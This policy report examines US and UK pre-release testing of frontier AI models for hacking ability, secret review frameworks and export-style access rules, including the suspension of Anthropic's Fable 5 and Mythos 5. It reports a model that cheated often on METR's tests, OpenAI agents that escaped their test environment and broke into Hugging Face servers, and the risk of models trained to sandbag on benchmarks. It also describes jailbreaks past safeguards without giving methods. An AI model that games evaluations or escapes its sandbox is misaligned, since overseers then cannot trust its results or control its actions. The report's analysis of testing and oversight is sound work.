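The small number of attempts also makes the results uncertain. UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it seven times, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide by chance about 7% of the time. In another simulation, Sol finished none of its ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a capability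 that would matter to a patient attacker.

Testers' impressions also differed. Irregular judged Sol as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, or slightly better. In Irregular's tests, Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including one that let people with read-only access to a database change and delete its contents. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete alone, didn't consider Sol's score a robust measurement because the model cheated so often on its tests.

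A review of a few weeks is therefore good for finding faults that a developer can repair before launch, but much less able to show that a model can't do something dangerous or that nobody will get past its filters. This suits a voluntary review without a verdict, in which officials share their findings and the company decides how to respond. Lutnick's wish for a "tested and approved" model is much harder to meet, because approval suggests an assurance that testers can't give after two weeks and probably can't give after 90 days.

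### CAISI's capacity and independence

Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" on the day GPT-5.6 came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He was one of the few people who had seen the testers at work, but he would also need the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

CAISI, however, has a small budget and has had unstable leadership for most of 2026. ABC News reported in November that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre on top of his own job. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests it thought the testers lacked resources.

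Kahn noted in May that CAISI's experts also don't necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced hacking expertise found in parts of the national security establishment. The danger of a hacking tool depends partly on what foreign intelligence services can already do, much of which is secret. The June order addresses this by letting the NSA decide which models are covered, but it doesn't guarantee that the people who test a model will see the same intelligence as the people who decide whether it is covered. The officials above both groups were also changing. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum in the administration's top cyber posts by late November.

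That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

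The critics worry about pressure in favour of the industry, but the GPT-5.6 case suggests that pressure could also work against it. Under the move planned in October, three senior CAISI officials would answer to the heads of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back. Testers who report to the people who requested a delay may find it awkward to conclude that the delay was unnecessary, or to report a serious flaw once those people want the model released.

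Publishing the results would be the obvious check on these reviews. The Associated Press compared CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data, so anyone can question a lenient rating. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a jailbreak would help criminals use it. But UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 show that a developer can publish the number of attempts, the success rates and the testers' main reservations without revealing the method.

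### Whether American or British testers go first

When Trump was about to sign the May draft, a technology industry source asked Axios whether a company that gave the US government a model for up to 90 days could share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The order he signed in June leaves this unclear. It places US government access before release to "other trusted partners". If that phrase includes foreign testing institutes, the US gets access first. If it covers only the banks, utilities and software companies that use the model, a developer can give British testers access at any time.

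In September 2026, a request that US testers see new models before UK AISI made the first reading more likely. The request is reasonable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American software is militarily valuable, and a government would want to know about it before any foreign state does, even a close ally. CAISI's findings would also be more useful to officials if they had them before another country's results shaped the discussion.

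The downside depends on whether the launch date moves. If it doesn't, UK AISI starts later and has time for fewer rounds of attack and repair before the public gets the model. Those rounds uncovered the most serious safeguard failures that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.6, and CAISI has published no work on the model that could replace them. If the launch is delayed to give both institutes their full time, the developer waits longer and has a stronger reason to skip one of the reviews.

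Giving both institutes access on the same day would avoid this trade-off. Many testers can query the same model at once, so the obstacle is mainly political. American officials would have to accept that the British institute might find the worst problems first.

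## Security benchmarks: what they measure and what they make companies do

The June order reserves its review for covered frontier models, which are identified by a test of how well a model can break into computers. Companies and officials also use "security standards" to mean tests of a model's safeguards, or rules for protecting its parameters from theft. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, filters that no customer can get past are useless once a thief has copied the parameters, because the thief can run the model without the filters.

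### How well a model can hack

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model counts as "high" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases a "high" model. A "critical" model also needs them during development, when the June order requires nothing.

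Both thresholds depend on judgment rather than a score. OpenAI's staff run hacking tests and then decide whether the results amount to, for example, automation against a "reasonably" well-defended target. This lets them consider evidence that no test designer foresaw, but it also leaves room for wishful thinking when the company wants to launch. Still, OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the thresholds affect what it does.

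The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. It listed cyberattacks as an area to investigate and mentioned phased release as a possible response. Without a fixed threshold, a developer can respond flexibly to test results, but customers can't predict when it will hold a model back, and nobody can check its decisions against a threshold.

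### How well the safeguards hold

Someone has to decide what a model's safeguards should block before anyone can test them. For its model Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, are normal work for security professionals, but Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to tell who is asking. Low-risk dual uses include looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

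Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the model's use and sort the requests. They also block a large fraction of the low-risk requests, because Anthropic sets a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it refuses so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These refusals mostly hurt defenders, such as an administrator who wants to check her own company's software. A developer has a good reason to keep the margin wide if it expects officials to judge it by its worst failure and not by how many honest customers it turns away.

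Developers and governments have no agreed way of describing how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft scale after the June suspension of Fable 5, hoping it would give both sides consistent terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

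- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which graders can raise, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower. If the capability gain is zero, graders stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

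Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. This makes sense as a measure of what one jailbreak adds, but it makes a developer's grade depend on its competitors. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, the next jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do and may get a lower grade, even though attackers are better equipped than before.

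Under Anthropic's draft, a technique can score zero for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. UK AISI could therefore lower the grade of the universal jailbreaks it found in GPT-5.6 by not disclosing them, even though a criminal might find them independently. It would be better to score separately how many people know a technique and how hard it is to find. Developers who use the draft to grade their own failures may also be biased, because a company under pressure from officials will prefer a low score.

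### How well the company guards the parameters

The best-known scale for protection against theft comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop. ("Weights" is another word for parameters.)

| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop | Rough budget of the attack |
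|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion |

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard of its own, ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies from stealing the model's parameters, but not sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targets the company. Among other measures, Anthropic began requiring two people to approve access to the parameters and limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the parameters are a very large file, the limit would slow down a thief copying them and give staff more chance to notice.

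Such measures slow down a company's own researchers, who have to ask permission before working with a model. A test of hacking ability doesn't cause these daily delays or show whether a company has accepted them. The June order requires protection against hackers and insiders, but only as a condition of the government's access to a model. It sets no standard for the copies the developer keeps, which a thief would target first.

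### The classified benchmark

Section 3(a) of the White House order asks officials to create a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn how its model performed without learning how close it was to the threshold.

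Part of the definition has leaked to Axios. People briefed on White House meetings on 4 August said the August framework limits the label to state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk and are closed-source, meaning the company doesn't release their parameters. They said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

That phrase could change which models the government reviews. Suppose the best model in August solves 40 of an agency's 50 break-in tasks. The following March, a second developer's model also solves 40, but the best model by then solves 48. The two models that solve 40 are equally dangerous by the agency's own test, but only the August model is clearly state-of-the-art. If officials read the phrase strictly, a developer could avoid review by staying a few months behind the leader.

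Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so reviewing one beforehand would be more useful than reviewing a closed model of the same ability. Officials may have reasoned that the strongest models are closed, or that trusted partners make little sense for a model anyone can download, but they haven't explained the choice publicly.

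### What a fairly good test gets wrong

No test of hacking ability is perfect, and a small error rate can have large effects. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year and 4 of them are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag, on average, 3.2 dangerous models and 1.6 harmless ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. The share is this high because there are four times as many harmless models as dangerous ones. The test also misses an average of 0.8 dangerous models a year.

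The table compares this with three variations.

| Situation | Models flagged | Share flagged wrongly | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.8 | 33% | 0.8 |
| Lower threshold: catches 95%, wrongly flags 30% | 8.6 | 56% | 0.2 |
| Developers train for the test: catches only 50% | 3.6 | 44% | 2.0 |
| Half of the models are dangerous | 9.0 | 11% | 2.0 |

Lowering the threshold catches 0.6 more dangerous models but wrongly flags 3.2 more harmless ones, which means about five needless reviews for each extra dangerous model caught. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a review takes a few days alongside the company's own testing and a missed model could help someone shut down a hospital. It is less worthwhile if the label keeps a model from most customers for months. The right threshold therefore depends on the label's consequences, and officials who add new consequences should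 reconsider the threshold.

The last row may be closest to where the industry is heading. As more models become dangerous, a flag is more likely to be correct, but the test also misses more dangerous models. With the original test, misses rise from 0.8 to 2 a year, even though it catches the same share of dangerous models.

Hacking tests measure what a model can do when asked, so even an accurate one doesn't show what the model might do unasked. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their environment during internal testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the August framework, cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, that found about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that safety researchers can't tell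 whether the government tests for this kind of failure. The order mentions only capabilities, so it gives no assurance that the government tests for it.

### The NSA as author and judge

Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, but the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model crosses it, and the Federation of American Scientists assumes the director does both.

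The NSA is a sensible choice for setting the threshold because it knows more than almost anyone about what foreign hackers can already do, and a model is mainly dangerous if it gives them something new. But the NSA would have trouble noticing mistakes in its own test. When it clears a dangerous model, the model gets no further review under the order and appears safe until somebody misuses it. A second team could find such mistakes much earlier by testing a sample of cleared models.

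The Federation published a plan for this in October 2026. The Pentagon would appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The plan's candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal use. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but it considers both manageable. Separately, NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

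The plan's weak point is the centres' independence from the government. They rely on federal sponsors, in several cases the Pentagon, which also oversees the NSA, and a laboratory may hesitate to criticise its main customer's test. The plan would still be clearly better than no outside check, because a laboratory that repeats the NSA's tests creates a written record of any disagreement. Members of Congress with the right clearance could ask to see that record without making the benchmark public.

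### The case for a secret test and the case against

The best reason to keep a test secret is that developers can train for it. A company that knew the exact tasks could teach its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact for users who ask for something slightly different. If half of the dangerous models escaped detection this way, the test would miss two a year instead of 0.8, as the table shows. Even if nobody cheats, a new model may memorize tasks and solutions that have leaked online, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. The tasks may also reveal which attacks the NSA worries about, or flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

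The threshold is harder to hide from developers than the tasks. The order lets a developer ask about models still under development. If the government clears one version and flags a stronger one, the developer learns that the threshold lies between them. A developer that could choose which versions to ask about would need only five answers to narrow the threshold to a thirty-second of the original range. Officials could limit the number of questions, but a company that regularly builds strong models will still learn roughly where the threshold is, which gives firms already in the process an advantage over newcomers.

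The main argument for publishing the threshold for review is that companies need to know it to plan releases. The full government review and a month with trusted partners together take about two months, and a company has to reserve computing power and make promises to customers well before that. If it learns late that its model is covered, it must either break those promises or decline the review. If it allows two months for every model as a precaution, it delays models that nobody wanted to review. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies were seeking early clarity in August for this reason.

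An uncertain company might also weaken a model's cyber skills more than it needs to in order to stay below the threshold, which would take a useful tool away from people who repair software. A bolder company might stop asking, since the order doesn't require it to ask. It is hard to know whether either has happened, because companies rarely disclose such decisions.

Officials could resolve most of this conflict by keeping the benchmark's tasks classified while publishing the kinds of ability they test, a description of the threshold in words, the deadlines for an answer and a rough error rate. OpenAI's framework already describes its thresholds in words that anyone can read, and a developer would find it hard to cheat using only such a description. Companies could still learn from a general description which skills to hide, but that risk would be small compared with the benefit of letting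 every developer plan.

### The fight over the August framework

The August framework, a separate document from the benchmark, covers how a developer asks about a model, how the government protects a model in its care and who gets early access. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but has no provision for classifying the framework, so many people expected to be able to read the framework. When reporters asked about it on 3 August, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with selected companies. The administration had no plan to publish it and would give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

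Officials had already become more secretive about test results. Gizmodo reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those responsible for halting CAISI's public reports. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter that raised the matter with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Both men's offices later became defendants in the lawsuit over the framework.

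Pressure to publish the framework came from both left and right. On 9 September, 28 organisations signed a letter led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns for less regulation. The signatories accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source firms had generally been outside the talks. The signatories added that Congress was trying to write its own rules for frontier AI and needed to know what the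 administration was already doing.

Protect Democracy requested the documents from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its complaint, it said it wanted the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, their names and the criteria for giving or refusing access to a model, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked the court to move quickly, arguing that the information would be out of date within weeks as each new model went through the process. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists supporting statements from several outsiders, including California state senator Josh Becker.

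By mid-September, the White House science office had released the first documents, 132 pages with almost all the useful content blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of the AI industry, but readers can check his description against the pages, which Protect Democracy posted online.

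The government's fullest answer came on 30 October, when it refused to release 30 more records, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A draft executive order dated 24 May discusses legal authority. The government cited it as the record that covers the legal basis for the framework.
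- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview and more than a month before officials finished the framework. Unless whoever wrote the list applied the term "covered model" in hindsight, officials were already treating at least one model as covered before the procedure for deciding which models were covered was complete.

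The government relied on three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act for the framework. One protects national security, another protects information that a separate law keeps secret (here a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information), and the third protects internal advice and presidential communications. The government stated in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

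That claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official suggested in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government now seems to be treating the framework as classified, although its own official had described it as unclassified. The government could have classified it later, or the official could have been speaking loosely. But officials had already discussed the contents with company staff, who would have needed security clearances if the material was classified at the time. Those meetings also make it harder to argue that the framework was purely internal advice, though the protection for presidential communications might still apply.

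Neither the coalition nor Protect Democracy asked for the test, so the argument that developers would train for it doesn't settle the dispute either. A page that tells developers whom to contact and how soon to expect an answer wouldn't help anyone disguise a model's hacking skill. If the framework contains more sensitive passages, such as details of how the government stores a model, officials could black those out. But they told Protect Democracy that they couldn't reasonably separate any part for release.

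The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The refusal of 30 October kept it secret, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claimed exemptions in the documents it reviewed. If a judge examines the seven pages privately, as judges sometimes do in such cases, the government will have to justify its secrecy line by line to someone outside the executive branch.

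## Access rules: who may use a model, and when

After a developer or an agency decides that a model is dangerous, someone still has to set an access rule, which determines who may use the model and from what date. A safeguard, by contrast, limits what the model will do for any user. For example, a hospital's security team might want a model to look for holes in the hospital's network. An access rule could keep the hospital from getting an account, while a safeguard such as a filter could block the request even if the team had an account.

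A developer with good filters can give access to people it hasn't vetted, and it can loosen the filters for people it has vetted carefully. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model both ways, as Fable 5 for the public with heavy safeguards and as Mythos 5 for approved organisations with fewer.

### Customer, place and nationality

| Rule | Who gets in | What the developer must know | Typical mistake |
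|---|---|---|---|
| By customer | Organisations or people it has vetted | Who holds the account, and what they do | Leaves out a good defender nobody thought of |
| By place | Users in permitted countries | Where each request comes from | Lets in a foreign spy who rents a server in Virginia |
| By nationality | People with permitted citizenship, wherever they are | Each user's citizenship | Shuts out a trusted foreign engineer but admits a domestic criminal |

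Rules based on who the customer is are the easiest to apply, because a company knows whom it bills. Rules based on location take little effort to apply, but some people get around them. Anthropic, for example, prohibits all use of its products in China (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

Nationality rules are much harder to follow, because few software companies ask their users for a passport. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it abroad, which is called a "deemed export". The regulations normally exempt permanent residents and refugees, so a developer may need to know a user's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

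### Project Glasswing

The June order's trusted partner idea resembles a customer rule that Anthropic had already applied for two months. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public and give it to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch group: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

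Members were to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws and fix them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It picked the first members, though maintainers of open-source projects could apply.

Anthropic explained its choice of members more fully on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model. Many were suppliers whose software runs in power, water, healthcare and communications systems. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according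 to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

When places are scarce, it makes sense to choose members by how much harm an attack on them would cause, but this favours large organisations. A regional hospital would never qualify, though it would benefit if the maker of its patient-records software did.

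The US government influenced who could use a model before any published rule gave it that role. Anthropic sent officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked.

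Together, the 111 names and the 50 additions roughly match the number Anthropic announced on 2 June, so officials may have approved only about two-thirds of the expansion in advance. Anthropic seems to have treated their approval as advice on its own list, while officials saw it as a limit. A written rule about who could add members would probably have prevented this misunderstanding, which lost Anthropic trust it needed a few days later.

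### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

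On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to do so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, he required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

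By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that far fewer people would have lost access if Anthropic had collected nationality data, which it avoids doing for privacy reasons. But asking users to declare their citizenship would have been poor protection against a criminal charge, so Anthropic would have needed to check documents for a product that, by its own count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

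Senior technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The models came back in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for a set of approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
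| 1 July | Back worldwide | Still limited to approved US organisations |

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it was the more dangerous model. It had a short list of users, whom officials could approve by name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the approved group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had no such list, so officials could restore it only if they trusted its safeguards.

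Lawyers disagreed about whether Lutnick had the power to do this. He used an "is informed" letter, which can require a single company to get a licence for a particular item without a public rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never meant these powers to cover a service that the public uses over the internet.

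Much of the dispute is about what a user receives. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, not a copy of the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog observed that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than particular answers. It added that the Commerce Department had previously said potential access alone to controlled information doesn't count as releasing it. On that view, Anthropic had exported very little. A defender of the order could reply that renting out a hacking tool is as dangerous as selling it, but this would be a reason to change the law.

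On 18 June, House members wrote to Lutnick that his action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

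### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, by then a White House adviser, gave the government's version, saying that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then reluctantly issued the controls. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relayed a report that Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order.

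According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's launch, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. In its first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it revealed were minor and already known. The company argued that recalling models for such findings would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

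The complaint about the June order is weak because Anthropic had no review procedure to follow when Fable 5 came out. The order was a week old, and agencies were still designing the review.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. The company reported that eight other models could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and two from OpenAI. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the tests. Officials insisted that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities but published no tests of their own.

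It is harder to tell who was unreasonable on the phone, because the accounts come from both sides' sources and no transcript is public. An official with a deadline could easily mistake an executive's argument that a flaw is too small to justify a recall for a refusal to fix it.

The jailbreak also doesn't fully explain the form of the order. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted users. Albergotti reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. Officials had threatened export controls over the telecommunications company a couple of weeks earlier, and the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

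Officials may have used export law, which works through nationality, only because it was the fastest power available. Most likely, Amazon's finding triggered the order, and the earlier quarrel over foreign members of Glasswing had made officials ready to issue it.

### The terms of return and the new filter

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The arrangement is therefore provisional, as the title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) suggests. Anthropic's commitments resemble those in other voluntary schemes, but Lutnick had already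 shown that he could restrict the company's models if it broke them.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work beside those testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. It also promised to warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Most of these commitments go further than the June order, which doesn't ask developers to provide staff or computing power.

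Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its own assessment.

The new filter refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but gave no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Even a small error rate would annoy a lot of people. If programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day and the new filter wrongly stopped one more in every 200, there would be 50,000 extra refusals a day. When the filter stops a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to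 Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so the programmer still gets an answer.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the filter added little security, because an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. This jailbreak would get the lowest grade on the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards. But the filter made it possible to end the ban, and for the company that benefit far outweighed 50,000 refusals a day, some of them to customers who had never tried to misuse the model.

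### Four hard cases

Under Lutnick's first letter, a Canadian researcher on a work visa in San Francisco could not use Mythos 5, even if she had helped build it. The controls therefore covered internal deployment, which the June order does not. His second letter, on 26 June, exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved partners, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, the researcher was formally allowed to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not the version meant for the public.

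A hostile government can put pressure on an employee whose family lives under its control, so the worry about foreign staff is serious. But nationality is a crude way to find such people, and it misses an American who sells secrets for money. Background checks and limits on copying the parameters deal with insiders more directly. A broad ban may also backfire by driving away researchers, who would take their knowledge with them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported Gary Marcus's argument that a ban would likely convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home.

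Allied governments fared worse than foreign employees. The June letter applied the same rules to British and Russian officials, and the approvals of 26 June covered only American organisations. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, which on paper included the older Mythos Preview, so an ally could lose access to the new model but keep a similar one.

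A government has good reason to be careful about giving even allies access, because each additional user creates another opportunity for theft. But British testers had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and cutting off such testers makes further faults harder to find. Export rules for other technologies often sort countries into groups with different terms. A rule for AI models could do the same, with named agencies in allied countries cleared in advance.

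Cloud resellers create a different problem, because the developer may not know who the final user is. Anthropic supplies Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One of their customers may build it into a sales program, and a client's employee in Mumbai may use that program without knowing which model it runs on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to trace all such connections, including those that switch to the newest model automatically.

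Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the company's current rules for security professionals. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely, which is the riskiest kind of resale. But a security firm can get approval to use the model on a client's behalf if its own staff review the results and the client never types a request. These rules are strict, but they keep responsibility with someone Anthropic has vetted. Most approved organisations can't use the program through Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of suspicious activity.

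Access rules can restrict an open-weight model only before its release, because nobody can recall it afterwards. American export rules also generally exempt software that its maker has published for everyone, so a developer could avoid a licence requirement by publishing its model, unless officials acted first. American officials have even less control over foreign models. Lutnick's letter did not restrict the use of Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that matched Fable 5's demonstration. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company known for open-weight models.

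### A head start for defenders, and who gets it

Giving defenders early access to a model can help them because attackers can't use a flaw that has already been fixed. If both sides get the model on the same day, they race to find flaws, and attackers have the advantage because they need only one that nobody has fixed.

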